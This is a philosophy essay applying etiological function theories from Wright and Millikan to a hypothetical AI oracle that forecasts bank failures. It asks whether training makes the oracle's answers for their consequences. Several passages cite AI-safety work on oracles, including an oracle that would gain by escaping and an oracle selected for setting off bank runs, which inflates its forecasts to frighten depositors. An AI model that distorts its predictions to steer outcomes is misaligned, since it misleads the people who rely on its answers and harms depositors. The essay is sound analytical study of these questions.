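# Etiological function theory and what selection for accuracy makes an output for

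## The question: what is a trained answer for?

According to etiological theories, a thing's function, or what it is for, is an effect of that kind of thing that explains why it exists or persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed defence of this idea by a philosopher, in 1973, though some biologists had already written about similar ideas. Ruth Millikan followed with a broader theory in 1984. Both were thinking of things such as organs and tools. Machine learning also raises the question of what a trained system's answers are for, because training changes the system based on how its earlier answers scored, which looks at least a little like selection.

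Suppose a journalist asks a forecasting system how likely a named bank is to fail within the year. The system gives a probability of 0.4, and the newspaper prints it. The answer informs readers who had no idea the bank was in trouble, alarms some of them, leads some depositors to withdraw their money, and uses a little electricity. Which of these effects is what the answer is for, and which are incidental?

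Researchers in AI safety call such a system an oracle because it only answers questions and leaves action to people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat this restriction as a way to restrain an AI that might be dangerous, but point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through what people do with its answers. In a small experiment, they trained a network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. They stipulated that each company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. Similarly, publishing a forecast of 0.4 for the bank may itself make the failure more likely.

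Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume, as a deliberate worst case, that their oracle maximises a reward and would gain the most by escaping. The etiological question, which comes before any such assumption, is how the oracle came to give its answers and whether anything in that history makes affecting depositors part of what the answers are for.

### Functions and mere effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat. The sound is useful, since a doctor can hear a faulty valve in it, but we would still say that the heart is for pumping and that the sound is a by-product. So an effect can be regular and useful without being a function.

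Etiological theorists look to the past to distinguish a thing's function from its other effects. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) describes how ancestral hearts, by pumping, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped bring about today's hearts, while their thumping contributed nothing. Wright's test, in short, is whether a thing is there because of what it does, so pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not.

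The same article raises a difficulty. My heart is supposed to pump my blood, but the ancestral hearts pumped other people's. The past explains why my heart is there, but it is less obvious how it determines what my heart should be doing now. The difficulty is greater for an oracle's answer, because quite possibly nobody has ever asked about this bank in this condition. There would then be no earlier answer to the same question whose effects could explain the present one. A theory that gives functions to answers has to give them to new ones, and Millikan's theory has a way to do this.

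Philosophers use "function" here in a sense that allows a thing to have a function it fails to perform. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when a defect prevents it from secreting any. Similarly, an oracle's figure could be badly wrong about a bank and still have the function of matching the facts. Defenders of these theories also take functions to be descriptive facts, from which no "ought" follows without further premises. If an answer had the function of emptying a bank, that alone would not be a reason to want the bank empty.

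People also speak of the functions of artefacts, often meaning what somebody intended them to do. A trackpad's function is to move the cursor because a designer meant it to do that. An oracle is an artefact, so its answers could in principle get functions from the purposes of its designers and users as well as from training. These two sources need separate treatment because a designer may want an oracle's figures to warn the public even though nothing in the training rewarded a warning.

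Whether the withdrawals are a function of the answer or only an effect matters because it may help predict what an oracle will return in other cases. Two oracles could both return 0.4 for the same bank on the same morning, with the same run on the bank afterwards, despite having different histories. The developers of the first adjusted it against the records of past banks until its figures fitted what had happened to them. The developers of the second had bet against banks, and kept whichever versions of the system set off the largest withdrawals. If 0.6 would frighten depositors more than the warranted 0.4, the second oracle seems likely to return 0.6, and the first does not. Knowing only that the oracles' answers have effects would not be enough to predict this difference, but knowing which effects had shaped each oracle perhaps would be.

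This is how the distinction bears on whether an oracle's answers are aimed at their effects. It does not settle the question, because hearts have functions but do not aim at anything as a person does. Having a function that concerns withdrawals might be part of aiming at withdrawals, or good evidence of it, or neither.

Philosophers have already applied etiological functions to AI, mostly to work out what a model's internal states represent. The practice is contested, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative. The bank case requires only a view about what the answer is supposed to bring about, which one can hold without a full theory of what goes on inside the network.

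### How a network comes to give its answers

In an etiological theory, a thing's function depends on its history, so the details of how a trained answer came about matter. Most current systems are neural networks, layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the network's output for a given input. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves.

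Training usually uses labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer, which engineers call the label. One example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* is a 15-year-old house with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, and its label is the price, $345,000. For the bank oracle, an example could be a bank's accounts from some past year, with a label y that is 1 if the bank failed within the following year and 0 if it did not.

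Language models are first trained on text, with the next word as the label. The probabilities they learn are therefore probabilities of words, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, and a high one does not mean that a claim is likely to be true. The bank oracle is simpler because it takes a statement and returns only the probability that the statement is true. A language model that writes "40 per cent" in reply to the journalist produces an English phrase as well as an estimate, and the difference will matter because the words have their own training history.

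A loss is a number that measures how far an answer lies from its label. For probabilities a common choice is the Brier loss, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

loss = (q − y)²

Here q is the probability the system outputs and y is the label. Suppose the oracle outputs 0.4 for a bank in its training records. If that bank failed, the loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it survived, the loss is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Lower is better, so 0.4, like any figure below one half, does better when the bank survives.

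The Brier loss is a sensible measure of accuracy because, when an oracle states one figure for a group of similar cases, the actual rate gives the lowest average loss. Suppose that 40 of 100 banks with similar accounts failed. An oracle that states 0.4 for each bank has an average loss of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Stating 0.5 or 0.3 for every bank would give 0.25. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule, which Armstrong and O'Rourke define as one whose expected value is best when the stated number equals the expectation of the quantity in question. The calculation for the banks takes the 40 failures as given, so it does not cover cases where the stated figure changes how many banks fail.

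Training uses the loss to change the weights. For each weight, the procedure calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on the current examples. This set of slopes is the gradient. A gradient step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate in Google's glossary controls the size of the move. With the Brier loss, the slope with respect to the answer itself is 2(q − y). For the failed bank this is 2(0.4 − 1) = −1.2, so a higher answer would have meant a lower loss, and the step pushes the answer on that example upwards. For a bank that survived, the same answer of 0.4 gives a slope of 0.8, so the push is downwards and weaker. The network that finally answers the journalist is the result of a great many such steps.

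Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training, replaces the label with a reward. A reward is a number that the system receives after producing an output, high for outputs that the developers want more of and low for the rest. It doesn't require a correct answer; human raters can supply it by marking which of two replies they prefer. In principle, a developer could reward the bank oracle according to how many depositors kept their money in the bank. Training would then make the kinds of answer that received higher rewards more likely.

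Developers also choose between whole networks. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from during or at the end of training. A developer may keep ten checkpoints of the bank oracle, compare them and release one. The comparison might use the Brier loss on old banks held back from training, or each checkpoint's record in a trial with real readers. That choice, along with the gradient steps, is part of the history that explains why this network, rather than another, is now answering questions about banks.

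### Two claims to test

One claim is that accuracy-only training does not give an answer the function of producing any of its consequences. Accuracy-only training here means scoring an answer solely by its match to a target that the answer cannot affect. The bank oracle's training meets this condition if all its examples concern banks whose fate was settled before the oracle existed, because the depositors in those records never read its figures. On this claim, the answer of 0.4 may have the function of matching the facts about the bank, but the alarm and withdrawals it causes are side effects, like the thumping sound of a heart.

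Much current thinking about safe AI relies on a similar idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts honestly predicting what actions will lead to with making predictions in order to influence outcomes. It proposes building a powerful predictor that only makes honest predictions, by keeping the effects of its answers out of its training.

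The companion claim is that outcome-dependent selection, which keeps, rewards or discards answers or models partly because of what the answers brought about, does give answers a function that concerns their consequences. The developers who had bet against banks selected this way openly, but a developer can also do it unintentionally. Bengio and colleagues warn that choosing between checkpoints by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. In the bank case, a developer who does this may care only about accuracy and may use the same Brier loss as before. But the labels now come from banks whose depositors had read the oracle's figures, so a figure that helped cause the failure it forecast will have scored well.

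The distinction between these two conditions does not match the one between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for, whereas supervised learning only produces better outputs for individual inputs. That may well be right about typical cases. But in reinforcement learning a developer can compute the reward from correctness alone, as in the training on mathematics problems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A developer can also decide to release a network that learned only from labels because of how it did in a trial on the public. An answer's function seems to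 depend on whether the answer's effects had any part in the score or the choice, rather than on the training method.

Both claims could be false. The claim about accuracy-only training would be false if some effect on depositors helped explain why the oracle answers as it does, even though no score had ever registered that effect. This claim concerns only training, so it would still hold if an answer's wording or its designers' plans gave it functions that involve affecting readers. The claim about outcome-dependent selection would be in doubt if a process could respond to outcomes and still select for something else. Suppose a developer withdraws one version of the oracle after its figures set off a run on a sound bank, and keeps another whose figures did not. The second version may remain because of the calm that followed its answers, or because of the accuracy that produced the calm.

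## Wright's test: it is there because of what it does

Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of function has two clauses. The function of X is Z when

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart's pumping satisfies both clauses, while its thumping satisfies only clause (b).

Earlier definitions had been much longer. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, attributes this largely to the theory of explanation that philosophers then held, which was developed mainly by Carl Hempel. On that theory, to explain something is to infer it from laws and other facts, either with certainty or with high probability. But nobody can infer that hearts exist from the fact that they pump blood and that people need it pumped. Wright had a looser view, on which an explanation only has to cite something that rules out certain alternatives or makes them less likely, and the context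 determines which alternatives matter. One can then explain why hearts are there by saying that they pump, without showing that there had to be hearts.

### How to read the two clauses

Wright uses "because" in clause (a) to explain how something came about, so the clause means that Z is part of the causal background of X. "Because" can also introduce evidence. Someone who says that a bank must be in trouble because its directors are selling their shares need not think that the sales caused the trouble. The causal background Wright has in mind can include somebody's reasons, so a spare key can be under the mat because it lets the children in.

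The phrase "is there" is deliberately loose. For a key it means that the key is in a certain place, for an organ it means that members of a species have it, and for a custom it might mean that people still practice it. It can also mean either that X arose or that X has lasted, and these may have different explanations. Godfrey-Smith prefers to define a trait's functions by what has maintained it during recent natural selection, and treats how it first became established separately.

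The word "does" causes more trouble for Wright's test. A sprinkler's function is to put out fires, even if it hangs from a ceiling for forty years without one. Wright can say that it is there because it can put fires out. But a badly diseased heart cannot pump, though pumping is still its function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) points out that Wright expressly refused to reduce "because X does Z" to a claim about what things like X have done before. This rules out the obvious remedy of saying that the diseased heart is there because other hearts pumped in the past. Millikan objects that Wright's refusal leaves unexplained how a truth about what X does now could cause X to be there now. Godfrey-Smith counts Millikan's theory as a refinement of Wright's, but Millikan denies that the two analyses overlap at all.

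Later etiological theorists take the historical reading. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, calls it the core insight of the approach because it avoids implying that an effect can bring about its own cause. In the rest of this section, "X is there because it does Z" means that earlier things of the same kind did Z and that this helped produce or preserve X, except where a counterexample depends on a different reading.

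Neither clause mentions usefulness, whereas rival accounts had roughly equated a thing's function with some useful contribution it makes. A belt buckle that stops a bullet is very useful to a soldier, but stopping bullets is not its function, because that is not why soldiers have buckles on their belts. A function also doesn't have to be useful. A counter on a bottling line can have the function of counting bottle caps even if nobody has any use for the total, because somebody put it there to count them.

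Godfrey-Smith uses a case that Richard Levins discussed in 1968. Many invertebrates, including fruit flies, develop faster in the heat and end up smaller as adults. In dry places, a large body helps keep fruit flies from drying out. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool places are dry, so the flies grow large where it helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the flies end up small where it harms them. The Middle Eastern flies benefit from the way their metabolism responds to heat, but on Godfrey-Smith's view this response does not have the function of fitting their size to the humidity. The benefit is not why they have the response, since they would have it anyway given the rest of their physiology.

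Clause (a) alone would count too many things as functions, as Wright shows with the oxygen in our blood. Oxygen combines readily with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells, and that is why so much of it is in the blood. If X is the oxygen in the blood and Z is combining with haemoglobin, clause (a) holds. But the oxygen's function is to take part in the reactions that release energy from food, not to combine with haemoglobin. Clause (b) excludes combining with haemoglobin because that is how the oxygen comes to be in the blood, not a consequence of its being there. The release of energy satisfies both clauses. It is a consequence of the oxygen's being in the blood, and our blood carries oxygen because our ancestors lived on that energy.

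The formula also doesn't mention evolution or designers, because Wright wanted it to cover both. An engineer fits a valve because it releases pressure, and a species keeps its kidneys because they clear waste from the blood. In both cases the effect explains why the thing is there, though only the engineer foresees it. Wright also left out natural selection because William Harvey had announced the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, knowing nothing of Darwin's theory. The idea of a single account for nature and design is older than Wright. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes how Goblot, a French philosopher of science, argued early in the twentieth century that functions are selected effects and that selection includes intelligent design.

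### Effects that keep their causes in place

The best-known counterexample comes from Christopher Boorse's reply to Wright, *Wright on functions* (1976). A scientist has connected a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. The scientist goes to mend it but breathes in the escaping gas and passes out, so the leak remains. The leak (X) is still there because it releases gas (Z), since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. The release of gas is also a consequence of the leak's being there. Both clauses hold, but nobody would say that the leak has the function of releasing gas or of knocking out whoever comes to repair it.

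Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast-moving stream. The current would wash the small rock away if it were not supporting the larger one. So the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, and the larger one stays up because the small rock is there. Again, the case meets both of Wright's clauses, but the small rock seems to have no function.

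Reading "is there" in Wright's test as "came to be there" would rule out the leak and the rock, but it would also rule out the functions of biological traits. Wear caused the leak and the current dropped the rock, so neither arose because of its effect. A new trait likewise arises by mutation, which does not happen because the trait will be helpful. Its effects matter only later, when they help to keep and spread it. A theory of biological functions therefore has to count effects that explain why a trait persists, and the leak and the rock also persist because of their effects.

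Some philosophers base functions on self-maintenance but try to limit which cases count. On their organisational theories, a part can acquire a function by contributing to a complex, organised system and thereby to its own persistence. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that such theories still count too many things as having functions and that three ways of tightening them fail.

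### Selection over alternatives

The more common repair is to restrict the kind of history that counts. In a 1991 article, Karen Neander holds that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan requires, very roughly, that the item be a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and that it exist because they performed it. In a later passage, which Buller quotes, Millikan adds that an effect counts as a function only if it caused the trait to be reproduced in preference to other traits. The leak fails these requirements because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that overcame the people repairing them, and it was not reproduced in preference to other leaks.

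Copying seems to matter more here than the comparison with rivals. Suppose fifty small rocks lie in the stream, and the current carries off all except the six that have larger rocks resting on them. These six have outlasted the others because of what they hold up. Holding up rocks still does not look like their function. The reason seems to be that none of them is there because an earlier rock held something up.

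Buller states the full requirement for the traits of organisms and calls it the strong theory. A trait in a living organism has the function of producing a certain effect if and only if

- earlier instances of the trait contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect, and
- selection favoured those instances over alternatives because of this contribution.

The first condition stops the effect of a fruit fly gene called segregation distorter from counting as a function. A male with one copy of a gene normally passes it on in about half of his sperm. This gene disables the sperm that carry the rival version, so it ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. The gene survives because it disables rival sperm, so if selection alone determined function, disabling them would be its function. But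 biologists reserve the word "function" for effects that generally help the organism.

The second condition requires that the trait be hereditary, that it varied, and that organisms with it did better than those with a variant, at least partly because of the effect in question. They must also have faced the same environment. If I lift a chair and you fail to lift an identical one that is bolted to the floor, this does not show that I am stronger. But the trait need not have beaten every possible rival. Godfrey-Smith would say that a moth's wing pattern has the function of camouflage if the pattern had displaced a significant range of worse ones, even if better ones had appeared and died out through bad luck.

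The strong theory denies functions to some traits that seem to have them, because those traits were never selected over an alternative. Buller imagines a hereditary trait that helps to produce eggs or sperm, in a population where no mutation ever created an alternative to it. On the strong theory this trait has no function, however much the organism depends on it. Neither does a helpful trait that spread by chance, or a part that was identical in all the competing versions of an organ, even if the organ could not work without it.

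Buller therefore prefers a weak theory, which drops the comparison. An effect is a trait's function if earlier instances of the trait contributed to the ancestors' fitness by producing that effect, and this helped the trait to be passed on. The egg-producing trait then has a function, but the leak and the rock still have none because neither is hereditary.

Buller argues mainly that the comparison does not help explain why an individual has a trait. I have a heart because my parents passed on the genes for one, and they lived to do so partly because their own hearts pumped. What happened to animals with worse hearts may explain why good hearts are common, but not why I have mine. Neander disagrees, arguing that complex traits need several mutations and that selection makes the complete set more likely. Suppose a trait needs genes A, B and C. Once selection has spread A and B through the population,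 one further mutation completes the set, whereas without B it would take two at once. Buller answers that this raises the chance that somebody in the population will have all three, but not the chance that any particular individual will.

Buller seems right if the question is why this heart is in this body. But people who ask what something is for often want to know why this kind of thing exists rather than another, and then the rivals matter. The second question is perhaps more natural for the bank oracle, since its developers could have released a different version.

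The weak theory has its own problem, because it seems to give a flying fish's weight the function of returning the fish to the water. The fish escapes predators by gliding, but it has to return to the water to live, and its weight brings it down. Its ancestors' weight therefore contributed to their survival. The biologist George Williams thought it absurd to give weight this function, when physics guarantees that the fish will come down. Buller replies that having weight is not hereditary in the relevant sense, because there could be no gene for weightlessness. But the reply does not cover a particular weight, say 7.6 pounds, which can vary with the genes. If that weight made the ancestors' glides more efficient, Buller accepts that making glides more efficient is its function, whether or not lighter or heavier fish ever competed with those ancestors.

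If a function requires a history, whether or not that history includes rivals, then the first instance of a new trait has no function, even if it helps its owner at once. Millikan also considers an exact double of a person, formed when scattered molecules happen to collide. The double's heart pumps just as well as the original, but it has no ancestors, so pumping is not its function. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. She can accept it because her definition is meant to resemble the chemist's definition of water, not to capture what people have in mind when they speak of functions. For the same reason, it does not matter to her that Harvey knew nothing about natural selection. Neander thinks this gives up too much, and defends the etiological theory as an analysis of the concept of function.

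Godfrey-Smith points out another loss, which matters more for trained systems. In Fred Dretske's 1988 theory, learning can give an inner state control over a movement because of what the state indicates. A rat might learn to press a lever when a light comes on because doing so has brought food. The brain state that indicates the light now causes the pressing, and it has that role because it indicates the light. This fits Wright's formula very well, but it is hard to see the state as the latest in a line of copies. Godfrey-Smith still accepts the restriction to copied things, to exclude cases like the rock. A network in training also changes as one continuing system, so it is not obvious that a theory built around copying applies to it.

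### The test applied to the bank answer

Let X be the answer of 0.4 and Z the withdrawals that follow when the newspaper prints it. Clause (b) holds because some depositors read the figure and take out their money. One could confirm this by asking them.

Clause (a) requires different evidence, about why the oracle gives answers like this one and whether the withdrawals that earlier answers caused are part of the reason. The developers' records should show what the loss measured and why the developers kept one version and dropped another. Clause (a) appears to fail if they fitted the oracle only to the records of past banks, and to hold if they chose it because of the withdrawals it caused.

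Accuracy fits the test less clearly. The oracle may give answers like 0.4 because such answers matched the records, which would satisfy clause (a). But it is unclear whether clause (b) holds, because matching the facts is a relation between the figure and the bank, which the figure does not cause in the way it causes a withdrawal. One way round this is to let Z be something a matching figure does cause, such as a low training loss.

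A case like the leaking hose can arise here too. Suppose 0.4 is a mistake that one analyst at the bank would have had corrected. The figure sets off a run, which leads the bank to dismiss the analyst, so the figure stays on the newspaper's website. It is now there because of the withdrawals it caused, and both of Wright's clauses hold. But no earlier answer had lasted by causing withdrawals and led to this one, so causing withdrawals is not its function on Neander's and Millikan's theories.

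Whether there were rival versions may also matter. Suppose the developers have only ever had one version and keep it running because its warnings make depositors more careful. On the strong theory, its answers do not have the function of making depositors careful, because no alternative lost out. On the weak theory they might, although one would have to say what takes the place of heredity when somebody simply leaves a system switched on. If there were two versions, one would also need to know that the developers had tried them under similar conditions. A version tried during a banking panic could have set off more withdrawals than one tried in a quiet year, even if both gave exactly the same figures.

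## Millikan's proper functions: how a new answer can have a function

Suppose the bank in the journalist's question has accounts so unusual that no system has ever given a figure for a bank like it. The answer of 0.4 then has no ancestors in any useful sense. Oracles may have returned 0.4 for other banks, but it was a good figure for some and a bad one for others, so the number's past does not explain why it appears here.

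In Millikan's theory, a thing can get a function through copying, or because a device with a function of its own made it while performing that function. She calls both kinds proper functions. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, traces "proper" to the Latin *proprius*, meaning "one's own", so the word does not imply praise.

### Copies and families

Millikan's 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, begins with copying, which she calls reproduction. Roughly, B is a copy of A if B resembles A and would have differed in the same way if A had been different. A photocopy qualifies because a smudge on the original would have shown up on it, and so does a downloaded copy of an oracle's weights. Two similar raindrops don't qualify, because a difference in one would not have produced the same difference in the other.

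Things copied from the same model form a family. Hearts do not quite fit this description, because if a surgeon had repaired my mother's heart before I was born, mine would not have shown the repair. Parents pass on copies of their genes. Millikan therefore counts hearts as a higher-order family, whose members all come from copied genes in more or less the usual way. The qualification "more or less" means that malformed hearts also belong to the family.

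For Millikan, an item has a direct proper function if it meets two conditions. It must belong to such a family and exist partly because earlier members performed that function. The lineage must also have survived because of a correlation between having a certain trait and producing the effect. The second condition excludes the stages of cycles, which seem to meet the first. Clouds make rain, the rain fills lakes, and the lakes evaporate into more clouds, so today's clouds exist partly because of what earlier clouds did. But a correlation needs cases where the trait is missing, and the clouds had no rivals that failed to make rain.

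It is less clear what a trained network's ancestors would be, since training alters one continuing system. In a similar case, where a rat has learned to press a lever for food, Mann and Pain (2022, *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*) treat the rat's earlier presses as the "ancestors" of its latest one. They count this learning as selection because the food made the rat keep one disposition rather than others, though they consider the relation between learning and natural selection unsettled. Whether gradient steps are also selection is a separate question. We can suppose for now that they are, and that they have given the network the direct function of producing figures that match how likely banks are to fail.

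### Normal conditions

Nothing performs its function in all conditions. A heart pumps only if it has vessels to pump into, and a mouse runs from cats only if it has air to breathe. Philosophers often deal with this by adding "under normal conditions", but defining these as the conditions in which the thing works properly would be circular.

Normal conditions can't be average conditions either. Millikan imagines throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. Average conditions for mice would then be those of outer space, where Amos would be disposed mainly to explode. Normal conditions also can't be the best conditions for Amos, because those would include a world without cats. Millikan again looks to the past for a solution, and she capitalizes "Normal" to mark the special sense.

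According to Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, a Normal explanation shows how things of a certain type have historically managed to perform their function. The most proximate Normal explanation is the least detailed one that leaves no gaps, and the conditions it has to include are the Normal conditions. For the heart, it would include the heart's structure, the circuit of blood vessels and the electrical impulses that make the muscle contract, but not where the impulses come from.

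A Normal explanation of the bank oracle's success might be that banks that later failed had tended to hold less capital against their losses, their accounts showed this, and the weights turned the difference into a higher figure. The Normal conditions would then include honest accounts and banks that fail for much the same reasons as before. They would also include the oracle's figures having no effect on what happens to the banks. This held in training because nobody at the banks in the records had read the figures. If publishing 0.4 starts a run, the accounts are no longer related to failure in the way the network's past success depended on.

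### The chameleon

A heart does much the same thing with every beat, but some devices have to produce different things on different occasions. Millikan's simplest example is an adding machine, which might return 237 one time and 257,000 the next. Described more generally, it does the same thing both times, because it returns the sum of the numbers entered. Its function is relational, meaning it has to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else.

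Her best-known example is the device in a chameleon's skin that rearranges pigment. She takes its function to be matching the skin to whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, warns that real chameleons may change colour partly, or even only, to signal to one another, but the example works just as well if we stipulate that the function is camouflage.

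Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a patterned carpet, and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. Millikan calls the carpet the adaptor. Given this carpet, the skin device has the adapted proper function of producing this pattern. The pattern is an adapted device, with the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon from predators. It has this function even though it is new, because earlier skin devices hid chameleons by producing patterns that matched their surroundings.

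As Roloff spells out, an adapted device inherits only the functions that its producer performs by making it. The skin device hides the chameleon by making the pattern, so the pattern inherits the function of hiding the chameleon. If the device also had the function of releasing a hormone, the pattern would not inherit that function, because the device wouldn't release the hormone by making the pattern.

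Millikan also denies that brown skin has a function by itself. Brown is useful on a brown log but dangerous on a green leaf, because the animal is hidden only when its skin matches its surroundings. Adapted and derived functions are therefore just the old relational function, described for the device's current surroundings.

### A new probability

The same terms apply to the bank oracle, on the assumption that its network has the function of matching:

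| Millikan's term | Chameleon | Bank oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the producer | Make the skin match the surface | Make the figure match the bank's risk of failing |
| Adaptor | This carpet | This bank |
| Adapted function of the producer | Make this pattern | Return 0.4 |
| Adapted device | The pattern | The answer of 0.4 |
| Derived function of the device | Hide the chameleon | Whatever earlier figures did, by matching, that helped to shape or keep the network |

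The last row matters most for what an answer is for. Strictly, the network is supposed to bring about matching, and the answer inherits as functions only the effects that follow from matching. If the developers fitted the network to old records, earlier figures produced a low loss by matching, and the low loss preserved the weights behind them. Withdrawals are not part of that series. If the developers had instead kept the network because its figures influenced depositors, influencing depositors would be part of the series. The new 0.4 would then inherit that function, even though nobody had ever seen a figure for this bank. So a new answer can derive a function concerned with consequences just as easily as one concerned with accuracy.

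It is still convenient to say that the answer is supposed to match the bank's risk, since the network produced it to match that risk.

A new answer gets a function in this way only if the network works by some general principle. Millikan makes an exception for an adding machine that looks up every sum in a huge stored table. It gives the right totals, but no relation between inputs and outputs explains how it does so. A network could likewise have memorised the fate of every bank in its records. Its training loss would be excellent, but its figure for a new bank would seem to have no function of matching that bank. Real networks may well combine memorisation with general principles, so one new answer from an oracle could have this function while another from the same oracle lacks it. Testing the network on banks held back from training gives some evidence about how far it relies on each.

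Millikan holds that we should describe a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing works. When we eat a newly bred fruit or drink Coke, our digestive systems are still doing what they were designed to do, because they break these down in the same way as older foods. A bank with odd accounts is probably like the new fruit if the weights handle it as they handled the others, but a question about tomorrow's football match would not be.

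So far, the network has needed its own selection history to have a function. Millikan's account of learning suggests how it could have one without that history. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, and the device responsible has the function of making the baby eat whatever the mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the baby acquires a brain state with the derived function of getting it to collect and eat sea urchins. A baby whose mother eats abalone acquires a different one. Training software may be like the otter's learning device. Programmers have copied such software for years because it produces networks that fit whatever records they give it. The bank records would then be the adaptor, and the network would be an adapted device that could have functions without having been selected over alternatives. The answer of 0.4 would be one step further removed from the copied software,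 and Millikan allows any number of such steps.

Garson finds this cumbersome because the theory denies functions to things that nobody copied and then restores them as derived functions. Garson and David Papineau prefer a broader theory on which a thing can have a direct function because it lasted while its rivals did not, even if nobody copied it. Roloff replies that derived functions are not an extra piece of theory. Anyone who accepts that the skin device is for matching has already accepted that it should produce brown on a brown log, and that the brown should then hide the animal. This seems right, and the broader theory also needs derived functions for the oracle, since today's figure has not outlasted anything, even if the network has its function because it outlasted other networks.

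### Wrong answers

Suppose the oracle returns 0.9 for a bank whose accounts warrant 0.1. The network still has the function of producing a matching figure, because its function depends on what earlier versions did, and the 0.9 is still a figure that was supposed to match. Without this, the theory couldn't explain mistakes. Millikan objects for this reason to accounts that define function by what a thing can do now. A can opener that won't open a can however hard you force it is still a can opener, and not a borderline case in the way a monograph might be a borderline case of a book.

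The same holds for derived functions. Roloff stresses that an adapted device has them as long as its producer made it in something close to the Normal way. If the process had to be entirely Normal, every belief our brains formed would be true, and every figure the oracle returned would be right. Millikan doesn't define how close is close enough. The oracle's figures would presumably keep their function if a single weight were corrupted. But if a fault scrambled all the weights and the machine kept printing numbers, I doubt they would still be answers supposed to match anything.

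A device can fail without malfunctioning. Roloff distinguishes a broken coffee machine from a working one with no coffee in it. An oracle with a corrupted weight is like the broken machine, while one that receives forged accounts is like the empty machine, because its network processes them as it has always processed accounts. A figure that is too low only because its publication started a run is also a failure without a malfunction.

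Training can also go wrong when the training mechanism works normally. Garson and Papineau discuss drugs such as nicotine and alcohol, which release dopamine directly in the brain. Dopamine normally follows a reward and strengthens the connections that led to it, but with these drugs it strengthens whatever connections led to taking the drug. They conclude that these connections have no derived functions. Roloff disagrees, because the strengthening proceeds as usual and only the source of the dopamine is unusual. A similar case would arise if a clerk swapped the labels "failed" and "survived" in part of the bank records. The gradient steps would work perfectly but produce a network that was badly wrong about certain banks. If Roloff is right, the network's figures for those banks would still be supposed to match their risk, although one could also hold that the network now has the function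 of matching the clerk's labels.

A device can succeed by accident too. In an example of Kingsbury's, a bright green chameleon sits on a brown log, and a passer-by moves it to some grass out of pity. Its skin has saved it from predators by failing to match the log. This is why a Normal condition isn't a necessary condition. In the same way, a forged set of accounts and a faulty weight could cancel out and give the right figure. The oracle would then have returned what it was supposed to, but not in the way that explains its past successes.

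A thing can also have a function that it very rarely performs. Sperm cells are for fertilising eggs, though nearly all of them fail to. Millikan gives the examples of wild seeds, most of which land on infertile ground, and newly hatched green turtles, few of which get past the birds on their way to the sea. The function depends on the few successes, because they produce the next generation. An oracle trained on accuracy is unlikely to succeed so rarely at first, since every miss adds to its loss, whereas a wasted sperm cell does almost no harm to the animal that produced it. The oracle's successes could become that rare if banks began to fail for new reasons.

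### What would count against the theory

Millikan thinks it is inappropriate to test her definition of a proper function against imaginary cases, because it is a theoretical definition, like a chemist's definition of water. A better objection would be that the real things people describe as having functions have no underlying feature in common, much as jade turned out to be two different minerals. She claims that organs, tools, words, customs and deliberate actions do have a feature in common, which is that they have the right kind of history.

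In *Biofunctions* Millikan is more modest. She says that arguing over the one correct analysis of function is pointless, and that the term should be kept only if it is useful.

I think this protects the theory from quick objections, but it also limits what the theory establishes. Someone may feel sure that an oracle's answer is for informing whoever asked, whatever happened in training. Their conviction does not refute Millikan, but she has not shown that they are mistaken about what they mean by "for" either. We still need to settle which notion does more to explain what oracles return.

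### Swampman and identical networks

Donald Davidson described the most famous imaginary case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroying Davidson and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, and held that Swampman has no thoughts because he has the wrong past. Other philosophers have used the case against etiological theories of function, which have the seemingly absurd implication that Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood.

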